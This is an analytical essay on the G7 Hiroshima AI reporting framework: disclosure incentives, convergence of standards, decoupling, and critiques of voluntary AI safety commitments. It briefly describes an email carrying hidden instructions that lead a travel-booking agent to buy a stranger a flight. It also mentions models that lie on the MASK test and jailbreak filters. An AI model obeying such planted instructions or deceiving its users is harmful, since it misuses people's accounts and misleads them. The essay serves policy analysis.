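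In the last row, even a perfect firm would gain nothing by reporting. Its standing would rise by 50 points with a fifth of its readers, which is worth 10 units, equal to the cost of reporting.

Attention also determines how much a firm gains by becoming safer. With half the audience attentive, a firm that already reports gains half a unit for each point it adds to its score. A firm that goes from 10 to 30 gains nothing, because it is still below the reporting cutoff of 40 and readers still estimate its score at 20. In this model, readers put the least pressure on the least safe firms, unless those firms can improve enough in one step to make reporting worthwhile.

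### Loosening the assumptions

The formula depends on the strong assumptions that all firms face the same cost, that a report reveals a firm's score exactly, and that attentive readers reason correctly about silence. It also assumes that attentive readers notice missing reports as well as published ones, which real people find difficult. In the model in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004), fewer firms disclose when people ignore silence, but more disclose when people ignore what firms publish, because a weak firm then has less to fear from publishing.

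In the AI example, suppose reporting is free and everyone reads the reports, but only half the audience thinks about the firms that are missing. The cutoff is then about 33, so a third of firms stay silent. If instead everyone notices which firms are missing from the OECD's list but only half open the reports, every firm files, even at a cost of 10. Even the worst firm files, because readers who don't open its report still assume 50. A full register could therefore mean that readers check which firms filed but rarely read the reports.

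Some firms may not know their own score. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that if some sellers are uninformed about their quality, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. In the AI example, with free reporting and a fully attentive audience, if only a fifth of firms don't know their score, every informed firm scoring below about 31 stays silent. This is a realistic worry about AI, since outsiders may be unable to tell a developer that never tested for a dangerous capability from one that tested and disliked the result.

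Reports also contain many facts, and readers get tired. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and a shrewd buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favorable fact he has heard. Few purchasing officers who read ten answers in a Hiroshima report are likely to assume that the other answers are no better than the worst of the ten.

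### When nobody can check the claims

This reasoning works only if readers can check what firms write or the law reliably punishes lies, as Grossman said explicitly. Buyers can count the oranges in a box, but if a doctor says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", nobody can establish whether this is true, partly because nobody has defined "best".

Two firms in the example have scores of 90 and 30, their audience is attentive, and a report costs 10. If readers can check the reports, they estimate the firms at 90 and 30. If they can't, any firm can write the same report as the safer one. Readers know this, so they estimate every firm at the average, 50. The safer firm loses 40 points and the weaker one gains 20. A firm that spends money to get from 30 to 60 receives no reward, so the reports put no pressure on firms, however many people read them. If readers also treat a missing report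 as a bad sign, every firm will pay 10 units to publish a glowing report and still be rated average.

Hiroshima reports contain both kinds of claim. If a firm ticks the box saying that a national AI safety institute took part in its red teaming, a journalist can ask the institute to confirm it, but a statement like "senior leaders take safety seriously" contains nothing specific to check. Other claims fall in between, such as who really decides on a release, because only insiders can check them. For these claims, the firm's own staff are the most useful of the five audiences, provided they are willing to speak up.

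Grossman suggested warranties as a substitute where checking is impossible. A buyer who can't judge how well a car was built can still see whether it breaks down, and promising to pay for breakdowns costs a maker of good cars less than a maker of bad ones. Tarn could offer the hospital $1,000 for every letter with a wrong or missing dose. If Tarn writes 50,000 letters a year and makes one such mistake in every 5,000, it would pay $10,000 a year. A competitor that makes one in every 500 would pay $100,000 for the same number of letters. If it refuses to match the offer, the hospital can infer that the competitor probably makes more mistakes, without reading either firm's report.

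Warranties of this kind work when both sides can see the failure, the buyer didn't cause it and the seller can afford to pay. The first condition is already a problem for Tarn, because somebody at the hospital has to notice the missing dose. The third condition fails for the most serious risks from general-purpose models, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

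## The view that common reporting leads to common standards

Customers and warranties can do little about harm that would fall on everybody. For such risks, many people want a standard that every developer must meet. Supporters of the Hiroshima framework think a shared questionnaire can help create one. They expect firms that answer the same questions every year to adopt similar practices, which governments can then build rules on.

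The organisations behind the framework make this case cautiously. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it said it was aligning the form with several risk management systems to promote "interoperability and consistency". Rules are interoperable when a company can use its work on one country's rules to satisfy another's. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, expects common reference points to "reduce regulatory fragmentation", according to a press release republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York. Business at OECD, which represents business federations in the OECD's discussions, called the framework a promising tool for "coherent global AI governance" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025).

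Japan's government, which started the Hiroshima process, has already included the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI in its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, from April 2024. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want other G7 members to draw on the Code too, in their laws as well as their guidance.

These supporters want somewhat different things. A company that sells in 30 countries saves money if the rules match, and it saves just as much if they are all lax. Someone who fears a catastrophe cares mostly about how strict the rules are.

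### Why organisations grow alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why organisations in the same field become similar, and describes three pressures. Under coercive pressure, an organisation conforms because it depends on a government or another powerful body. Under mimetic pressure, it copies its peers because it is unsure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them along when they change jobs.

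Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells a case that involved all three. The Reagan administration had cut the public money that WNET, New York's public television station, relied on. WNET had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and the uncertainty gave it a reason to copy other broadcasters. It also hired consultants, who were spreading a few models of good management around the country. They advised it to run its many small, independent departments from the top, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

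AI developers are in a similar position. Nobody knows for certain which safety practices work, staff move between a small number of firms, and governments are both regulators and customers. DiMaggio and Powell warned, though, that these pressures make organisations more alike without necessarily making them more efficient, and the WNET story gives no evidence that its programmes improved.

### How one practice could become a standard

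Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book travel, and the agent can read staff email and pay with a company card. The model inside it may pass every test, but somebody could still send an email with hidden instructions to buy a stranger a flight. To find this weakness, the developer has to assess the agent together with the mailbox and the card.

A common question raises the same subject with every firm that answers it. Since May 2026, the Hiroshima form has included a question about agents and the controls on them. There is almost no coercion at this stage because firms file by choice, though some probably file because their competitors have.

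The firms then need a common vocabulary. One may call a five-minute check an "assessment", while another uses the word for a month of attacks by outside testers. The answer options in version 2.0 help a little, and the OECD reports that filers of the first version asked for a shared glossary. Professional norms probably matter most, since lawyers, auditors and risk managers want terms they can defend to each other.

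Once firms use terms in the same way, readers can see how their practices differ. One firm might report assessing an AI agent together with the mailbox and payment card it uses, while another reports testing only the model. A risk manager at the second firm can show her executives the first firm's report and ask why their own company does less. Imitation is strongest at this step because executives who don't know which controls work tend to look at what respected competitors do.

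Somebody also has to collect the good practices in one place, because a firm can adopt a tool from a catalogue much more easily than a practice described in a rival's report. Version 2.0 links to the OECD's online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, and filers can name the tools they use or add new ones.

A ministry or trade association might then write guidance advising every developer to assess agents this way. The pressure at this step is again mostly professional, since the same few specialists tend to write the guidance and advise the companies that follow it. Japan's guidelines are the closest example. They show that national guidance can draw on the Code, but they came out ten months before the OECD launched the questionnaire, so they are not evidence that firms' reports help this happen.

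The last step is coercion, which can take several forms. A standards body can publish a formal standard, which firms must follow only if a customer or a law requires it. A hospital group or a ministry can refuse to buy from suppliers that skip the assessment. A parliament can pass a law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that voluntary codes can influence decisions on civil liability. If the travel agent pays for the stranger's flight and the customer sues, a judge may ask what a careful developer would have done, and widely accepted guidance is an obvious place to look. A practice could therefore gain legal weight without legislation.

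Buyers have pushed suppliers towards common standards in other industries. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, describe how a food industry initiative compared private safety standards, after which seven large retailers agreed to treat four of them as equivalent. A supplier certified under one of the four then didn't need a different certificate for each retailer. But those retailers were choosing between standards that already existed, and they controlled access to the shops. The OECD has less leverage because it controls access only to a web page and a logo.

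### Rules that change with experience

A standard for AI can go out of date quickly. The 2025 questionnaire had no separate question on agents, and a law written from the answers might have missed them too. Charles Sabel, an American legal scholar, and Jonathan Zeitlin, who studies public policy, have a theory of rule-making for such conditions, which they call experimentalist governance. It has four parts:

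- Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress.
- Local bodies decide for themselves how to reach the goals.
- In return, they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare those results with what other methods have achieved.
- Everyone revises the goals, measures and procedures in the light of the comparison.

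In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) found this pattern across much of the European Union's rule-making. For example, member states and EU institutions agree on a goal such as "good water status". They don't need to know the best rule at the start, because national authorities choose their own methods and report on them, and the group can change the common framework if one country's method works better than the others.

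The Hiroshima framework has some of these parts. The Code sets broad goals, firms choose how to pursue them, and the OECD collects reports every year. The OECD also revised the questionnaire after hearing from the first filers and running a pilot with organisations from seven countries, but the filers had mostly commented on the form. For the theory to apply fully, firms would also have to report which safety measures had worked, and the G7 would have to revise the Code's 11 actions accordingly. The filers also don't formally review each other's results. The OECD says filers would like regular workshops, which would be a modest start.

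Sabel and Zeitlin write that without some penalty in the background, participants in peer review may go through the motions or present misleading information that flatters them. Their remedy is a "penalty default", a fallback rule that everyone considers worse than a compromise. For example, when talks stalled in the Florence Forum, where European officials and companies negotiate rules for the electricity market, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. Companies that had been blocking a deal could expect to do worse under those powers than under a negotiated rule.

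The OECD cannot make such a threat. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be a government that says it will write the rules itself if the reports don't improve, and whose market is too valuable for the developers to leave.

### Why governments that disagree can take part

Callegari and Alaamer's *Diverging paths to AI governance* compares the main national approaches as of late 2025. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems that could do more harm. Britain asks its existing regulators to apply common principles, while the United States combines voluntary frameworks with state and federal initiatives. China requires registration and security reviews. Callegari and Alaamer, who work for the World Economic Forum, think the Hiroshima process can connect these approaches because it doesn't replace national law.

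A questionnaire doesn't require governments to settle their differences, as a treaty with binding limits would. No parliament has to change a law, and each government can interpret the answers however it likes. An EU official may read a firm's report as background for enforcing the AI Act, while an American official may cite the same report as evidence that firms behave well without such a law. More than 50 countries and regions have joined the Hiroshima Friends Group on these terms.

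Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) think experimentalist arrangements suit international problems for a related reason. No world government can set common goals, and a powerful country may be able to veto everyone else's solution but not impose its own. A weak agreement may be the only one available. But if governments accept a reporting scheme because it commits them to little, their acceptance is not evidence that they would accept common limits later.

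### Words, procedures and limits

Supporters of this view often use "convergence" for several changes, some much harder to achieve than others. Firms can adopt the same terms, the same procedures or the same limits, such as the test result at which a developer stops a release.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each report carrying out "red teaming for biological misuse" before releasing a model. The table shows how much they could still differ.

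| What the firms share | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | Ten biologists attack the model for four weeks | Software sends the model 500 questions overnight |
| Words and procedure | 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Its limit is 1 per cent, so it holds the model back | 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Its limit is 5 per cent, so it releases the model |
| Words, procedure and limit | 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The shared limit is 1 per cent, so it holds the model back | The same result and the same decision |

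In the first row, the two firms could tick the same box on the form. This might even leave a reader worse off than before, because the shared term hides a difference that the firms' own descriptions would have revealed. In the second row, the firms use the same terms, run the same test and get the same result, and a dangerous model still reaches the public.

Agreement on words doesn't by itself lead to agreement on limits, because a limit can cost a company far more to adopt. Birch can adopt Alder's vocabulary in an afternoon, but if it adopted Alder's limit, it might lose months of sales to less careful rivals. Imitation and professional norms can therefore spread words and some procedures, but a common limit probably needs a law or a very large buyer.

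Definitions become harder to agree on when something depends on them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that the EU and the United States were working on 65 shared AI terms, yet the meaning of "advanced AI" remained unclear. People could define it by the computing power used to develop a model, the size and quality of its training data, or the types of input it handles. The choice would affect which companies a law on advanced AI covers, so a dispute over the definition is partly a dispute over the law's scope.

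The OECD found that approaches to risk varied widely in the first Hiroshima reports. The developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a firm must add safeguards. Even if every such developer adopted thresholds, they would converge only on a procedure, since each could set its own thresholds as high as it liked.

Supporters can reply that nobody can compare a limit of 1 per cent with one of 5 per cent until both firms run the same test, and that firms can't do so until they agree on terms. That is a good reason to start with terminology. They can also argue that identical limits would sometimes be a mistake. If Birch sells its model only to a few laboratories whose staff it has checked, a 3 per cent success rate may be less dangerous than a 1 per cent rate in a model that anyone can use. It may then be enough for firms to publish their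 limits on a common scale and explain them, so that governments have specific limits and reasons to debate.

### Would firms settle on the easiest practice?

Firms could also converge on standards that are too low. The practices that nearly every filer reports are the easiest to turn into guidance and often the cheapest. Once the guidance exists, a firm that does more may question the extra expense. Companies also help design the questionnaire and have little reason to suggest questions they would answer badly.

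One way to prevent this is to combine a stable core of questions with modules that the OECD updates often. Everyone would answer identically worded core questions each year, so readers could follow changes over time. A module on agents could cover practices that only a few firms have adopted, such as assessing an agent with all its tools. If most filers came to do this, the OECD could move it into the core as something it expects of everyone and use the module to ask about something harder, so the least demanding firms would no longer set the standard.

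The best evidence that comparison can raise standards comes from forestry. After governments failed to agree on a forest convention, campaigners and companies set up the Forest Stewardship Council in the early 1990s to certify well-managed forests. Industry groups backed rival schemes. Retailers, government purchasing agencies and industry associations then compared the schemes in public. According to Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), this pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards, while the Council made its certificates cheaper and more practical. The schemes became more alike but still differed on important points.

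The forestry case had two advantages that the Hiroshima framework lacks. Buyers could insist on one certificate and reject another, and they could compare the industry's scheme with the Council's more demanding one. The OECD presents the framework as the only global one of its kind, so buyers have no stricter version to choose.

The OECD has also built only half of the design. Version 2.0 begins to introduce modules, but the OECD reworded the older questions, so readers can't tell from the answers whether standards have risen since 2025. They could begin to find out in 2027 if the OECD keeps enough of the current questions unchanged.

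## The view that voluntary reporting replaces accountability

Critics of voluntary reporting would point out that even if readers could compare firms' answers from year to year, a firm could improve its answers without improving anything else. They worry that a published report looks enough like accountability for people to stop asking for actual accountability, which requires somebody with the power to judge a firm and penalise it.

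Proponents of this view make four independent arguments. Firms may publish good policies and ignore them. Readers may have no power to act on what they learn. Voluntary reports may weaken the demand for laws. And the firms that report first may decide what counts as good practice.

### Good policies, unchanged work

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), tries to explain why organisations of all kinds set up similar departments and procedures, even though researchers kept finding that daily work didn't follow them. It argues that having a recognised policy makes an organisation look modern and responsible, which brings it resources and protects it from accusations of negligence, whether or not the policy improves the work.

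But standard rules often fit the actual work badly, and an organisation that enforced them and measured the results would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore let their work diverge from their policies, which is called decoupling. Goals become vague, managers leave specialists alone, and inspection becomes a formality. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore data on how many patients they cure. Outsiders cooperate too. Accrediting agencies accept an organisation's credentials at face value because maintaining a settled relationship is easier than inspecting.

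Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Outsiders can't easily judge AI safety, so a convincing policy has to stand in for the result. Meyer and Rowan's theory roughly predicts the OECD's checks, which don't cover the substance of the answers.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about the promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They scored 16 companies on what each had published about keeping those promises, and the average was 53 per cent. They warn that a public pledge "can give the illusion" of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

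A firm can also avoid a visible gap between its promises and its conduct by promising very little, since no conduct can breach a policy that guarantees nothing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations.

The gap between a company's safety commitments and its conduct is sometimes visible. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher for The Midas Project, a non-profit group that tracks AI companies' policies. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed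 for coding.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for signs of decoupling in how developers revise their safety frameworks. Zhu traced each commitment from one version to the next and asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn what had changed. Eight revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 changes that mattered. The accounts omitted 118 of these and mentioned the general subject of another 134 without making clear what had changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

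Developers' accounts also failed to identify 70 per cent of the commitments they had weakened, compared with 52 per cent of those they had strengthened. Ordinary mistakes would explain omissions, but not why the omissions favour the firm. Zhu thinks decoupling explains the pattern better but does not infer intent, since the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new measures. The study only compares documents, so it can't show what anyone did at work. AI models also did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently.

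Supporters can answer the critics partly with Meyer and Rowan's own work. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly back a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, partly to avoid embarrassment, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Supporters can add that outsiders caught xAI only because it had published a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, acknowledges that published documents can't show whether developers keep their commitments, which is as much a problem for the critics as for the supporters.

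Firms' policies may also be becoming more concrete. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for research, testing and deployment decisions. Violations of specific requirements are at least easier to detect.

### Readers without power

Even accurate reports may not enable people to govern AI systems. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, write that people who call for transparency usually assume that observing a system produces insight, which gives people the knowledge they need to govern it. They doubt this because people may see a system without understanding it, or understand it without being able to change it.

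The political scientist Jonathan Fox argued in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) that transparency works through shame, and that some people and organisations are shameless. He distinguished clear transparency, which gives reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible, from opaque transparency, which doesn't reveal how an institution behaves in practice. He also distinguished soft accountability, where an institution has to answer for its actions, from hard accountability, where somebody can punish it or make it pay compensation.

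Better questions and more candid answers could make Hiroshima reports clearer in Fox's sense, but they wouldn't create even soft accountability, because readers have no right to a reply.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI using Bovens's definition of accountability. American regulation of medical devices did best. The regulator publishes its decisions, advisory committees debate them in public, and it can recall a device. Voluntary commitments by AI developers failed on every part of the definition. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, and no outside body could object or demand reasons. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the difference in legal powers is clear.

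In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's account, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. The transparency worked, in that readers found and understood the passage, but no independent body existed to settle the dispute before the model's release.

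Development researchers have run into the same problem. A blog post from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, draws on a review of 48 studies of projects that gave citizens information. The review concluded that the power to act on the information matters. Sun-ha Hong makes the point about technology in *Why Transparency Won't Save Us*, complaining that people too often ask transparency "to save the day on its own".

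Supporters have some experimental evidence. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does transparency improve governance*, Archon Fung and Stephen Kosack selected 16 experimental studies and judged that 11 of the transparency initiatives had succeeded. Success depended heavily on context, including whether people could choose between competing providers. One initiative provided report cards for schools in Punjab, Pakistan. Parents can use report cards to choose a school, but readers of a report on biological risk have no comparable power.

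Many supporters also say they do not expect reports to be enough on their own. Bogen and colleagues write that public reporting by itself is unlikely to ensure that firms manage risk thoroughly. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an article the OECD published without endorsing its opinions, presents voluntary schemes as one part of a wider set of oversight measures. This answers the objection only if the other measures are also put in place.

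### Enough to hold off a law

Voluntary reporting could be a reason why nobody builds accountability mechanisms. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can use voluntary restraint to prevent political action. People who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money, so firms can stop them by offering just enough restraint that organising is no longer worth it.

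Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth 100 units to the public, and a campaign costing 50 would be certain to get it passed. Campaigning would bring the public a net gain of 50. If firms first adopt voluntary measures worth 55, the law would add only 45, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public then has no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid nearly half of what the law would have required.

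The public is also slightly better off in this example, with 55 instead of 50, so a supporter of voluntary reporting can welcome the result. But this assumes that people know what the measures are worth. If decoupling makes measures worth 10 look like they are worth 55, the public does not act and gets 10 when it could have had 50.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. If AI firms respond to threats in the same way, a reporting scheme that eased public concern would remove one of their reasons to work on safety.

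Experimental evidence supports the idea that voluntary reporting would reduce demand for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in an industry joined. The Hiroshima framework would therefore do most to weaken demand for a law if it achieved the full participation its supporters hope for. The effect should be weaker while Meta and the Chinese developers stay out.

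People already use the reports as an argument in policy debates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that some commenters on its draft objected to comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative because they publish safety reports and system cards.

California passed SB 53 anyway, and New York passed its RAISE Act. Critics say the firms influenced what the laws contain. Gallagher points out that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but let the developers write the frameworks and check their own compliance. Legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

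Supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that legislators could require safety frameworks because some companies had already written them and so provided a model for the law. A breach now carries a penalty (at most $1 million per violation in California). Supporters also argue that voluntary schemes can adapt faster than statutes. The article on the OECD site cites the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary frameworks gradually became common reference points. That comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that ignores internet standards can't connect its computers to anyone else's, while a developer that ignores a safety practice can still sell its model.

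### Who writes the standard

The OECD praises firms that disclose their practices for helping to shape a shared understanding of responsible AI. Critics see this influence as a conflict of interest, especially because, as Business at OECD notes, leading AI developers also advised on the framework.

Early filers could gain this influence without planning to. They would describe what they already do, and the most common descriptions would become answer options for later filers. An official who needed a list of established practices might then count how many filers chose each option, and would miss any safeguard that no early filer had used.

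Under developers' own safety frameworks, the same firm designs the standards, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. Rost calls this self-referential opacity. Publishing more wouldn't help much, because the firm would still have no outside overseer.

A firm that writes its own standard can also change it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. These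 may be good reasons, but only Anthropic decided whether they justified the change.

Checking firms against their own policies wouldn't solve this. Zhu notes that an auditor who works from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with it, so its more detailed promises are not legally binding. Gallagher expects that an audit against the less detailed framework would probably find nothing wrong. She contrasts this with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for American public companies and a federal regulator oversees the board.

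The strongest defence of letting developers set their own standards is that nobody else knows enough to do it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right about officials but wants independent experts to set the standards instead. Supporters of the Hiroshima framework can also point out that its 2026 revision extended membership beyond large model developers, as IT-Online reported. This dilutes the big developers' influence on general matters such as staff training, but less so on the most dangerous capabilities, because a metro operator is unlikely to challenge OpenAI on how to test models for biological weapons risks.

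### Drop the reports or add to them?

Someone who fully accepts the argument about laws could conclude that governments should stop promoting voluntary reports. A G7 scheme with a logo might be worse than nothing if it reassured legislators who would otherwise have acted. This conclusion holds only if the reports improve firms very little and a better law would have passed without them.

The critics named here mostly want to add to AI reporting. Wang and colleagues would make commitments more precise, tailor them to each company's role, and have companies publish what they did about each one, for instance after six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors with secure access to unpublished information verify developers' safety claims, so that nobody has to rely on companies "grading their own homework". Zhu would use legal requirements. California already requires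 developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks them to explain how and why a framework changed, but neither makes them list every change.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Precise promises with a follow-up report (Wang and colleagues) | Readers could tell a kept promise from a broken one | Nobody would have to act on a broken one |
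| A legal duty to list every change to a safety framework (Zhu) | Firms could no longer loosen a commitment unnoticed | They could still loosen it openly |
| Independent audits (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Auditors could find gaps between policy and practice | A firm with an easy policy would pass |
| Standards written outside the firms, plus audits (Gallagher) | Firms would no longer set their own test | The institution to write them doesn't exist yet |

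### The four disputed questions

Supporters and critics agree on a good deal, including that a report alone guarantees nothing. They disagree on four questions of fact, and the answers may not all favour the same side. For example, a firm could learn a lot from writing its report, even if the report helped to defeat a law that would have bound its less careful rivals.

1. Does preparing a report change what the firm does? Supporters expect staff to find gaps and close them, while Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts a better document and the same work.
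2. Do readers act on the reports? Supporters count on customers, investors and officials, while critics doubt that these readers have enough power.
3. Are the reports true? If readers can't tell an accurate report from a flattering one, a candid firm may look worse than its rivals and learn to say less.
4. Does voluntary reporting lead to binding common standards, or does it delay them? It could also do both, by bringing a law sooner and making it weaker.

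## Does preparing a report change what a firm does?

People who have written Hiroshima AI Process reports generally say the work was good for their firms, but nobody appears to have checked whether those firms then did anything differently. Studies of older voluntary schemes in the chemical and electricity industries have compared participants with firms that stayed out, and their results are much less encouraging than these accounts.

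### What the filers say

The fullest accounts come from the Tokyo interviews. Ema and colleagues approached all 19 organisations that had filed by the end of April 2025, and 11 agreed to talk. The online interviews, held in April and May, lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. The researchers usually spoke with the one or two people who had drafted the report, but in a few cases only with someone from the company's Japanese branch. The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

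Many participants described the benefits that supporters of self-examination expect, such as better coordination between departments. But all 11 participating companies were large, seven Japanese and four American. Five of the first 19 filers had fewer than 250 employees, by the size classes that Bogen and colleagues use, and none of those five took part. If reporting works by exposing missing procedures, these smaller firms should gain the most.

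The Tokyo researchers published sample questions about what firms found useful, whom they were writing for and what would persuade them to continue. None was about what the firms had changed, though it would have been early to ask, since the oldest report was only a few months old.

Bogen and colleagues reached more people, with 110 responses to their survey. They used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Only 24 organisations had filed, so few respondents can have known how filing affected a firm internally.

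The team directly asked filers whether completing the framework had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies. Filers could answer yes, maybe or no, and those who answered yes could explain. The published study doesn't report how many chose each answer. It concludes that the process gives firms a useful structure for clarifying responsibilities, finding gaps and consolidating policies, but warns that without evidence of how firms carry out what they describe, people may see the reports as a public relations exercise.

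The team also sought out organisations that knew the framework but hadn't filed, which could have served as a comparison group. It asked them what made filing difficult and whether they might file later, but not whether their governance had changed.

The study discloses some ties to filers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to the Brookings Institution, and one of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The study states that no donation influenced its findings, and much of its discussion of the reports is critical.

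The OECD also collected favourable feedback from filers, but it doesn't say how many found the process valuable or what it asked them. It runs the framework, so it has an interest in attracting more filers.

The time a firm spends preparing a report is some guide to how much it could have learned from doing so. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that this takes three to four hours, depending on what information is available and how much coordination the firm needs. If that holds for the final form, which has 31 numbered questions, a firm spends less than eight minutes on each question on average. In that time it could paste in an existing policy, but not discover that its engineering and legal teams disagree about who can stop a release.

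Several Japanese companies found the process harder, telling Ema and colleagues that explaining it to the relevant departments and coordinating them was a significant challenge. The OECD's estimate therefore probably fits firms that already have their answers, and those firms should learn the least. At other firms, some of the difficulty may have been useful, but some of it was presumably time spent waiting for colleagues to reply.

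### Why these accounts don't show an effect

All the firms in these accounts chose to file, and they judged the internal benefits themselves. Often the judgement came from the person who had asked colleagues to help with the report. Nobody asked the same questions of similar firms that hadn't filed.

The filers chose to take part, so they might have improved without the questionnaire. Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011) faced the same self-selection problem when they evaluated two American climate programmes. Staff may also have credited the questionnaire with changes that their company was making anyway, for instance to prepare for the EU's AI Act.

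People from Rakuten and ABEJA describe specific things they noticed while writing their reports, and it is reasonable to believe them. So staff can learn from preparing a report, but it remains unknown whether a firm then changes its releases, testing or staffing.

### Anthropic's review of its own policy

Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of whether its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had worked. The assessment, released with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, described the theory of change behind the 2023 original and compared it with what had happened.

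| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | What it says happened |
|---|---|
| The policy would make the company treat safeguards as requirements for launching models | It did. To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 |
| Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws | They did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and California, New York and the EU began to require published frameworks |
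| Clear capability thresholds would help to build agreement about the risks | This mostly failed. Models came close to thresholds, and the available tests couldn't settle whether they had crossed them |
| Governments would help with safeguards that no company can achieve alone | Government action has been slow, and safety has gained little traction at the US federal level |

Anthropic's evidence for the first row partly depends on judgement. Some other developers have built similar filters against bioweapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its influence, but it could equally be that they would have built them anyway as their models improved.

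Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, describes how the policy changed daily work. Stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, involved many departments. Engineers had to build filters into live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that offered the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that without a public goal, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

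The policy had a more mixed effect on information security. Staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees who already had access to the models. The company focused on a few measures, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected less glamorous security work.

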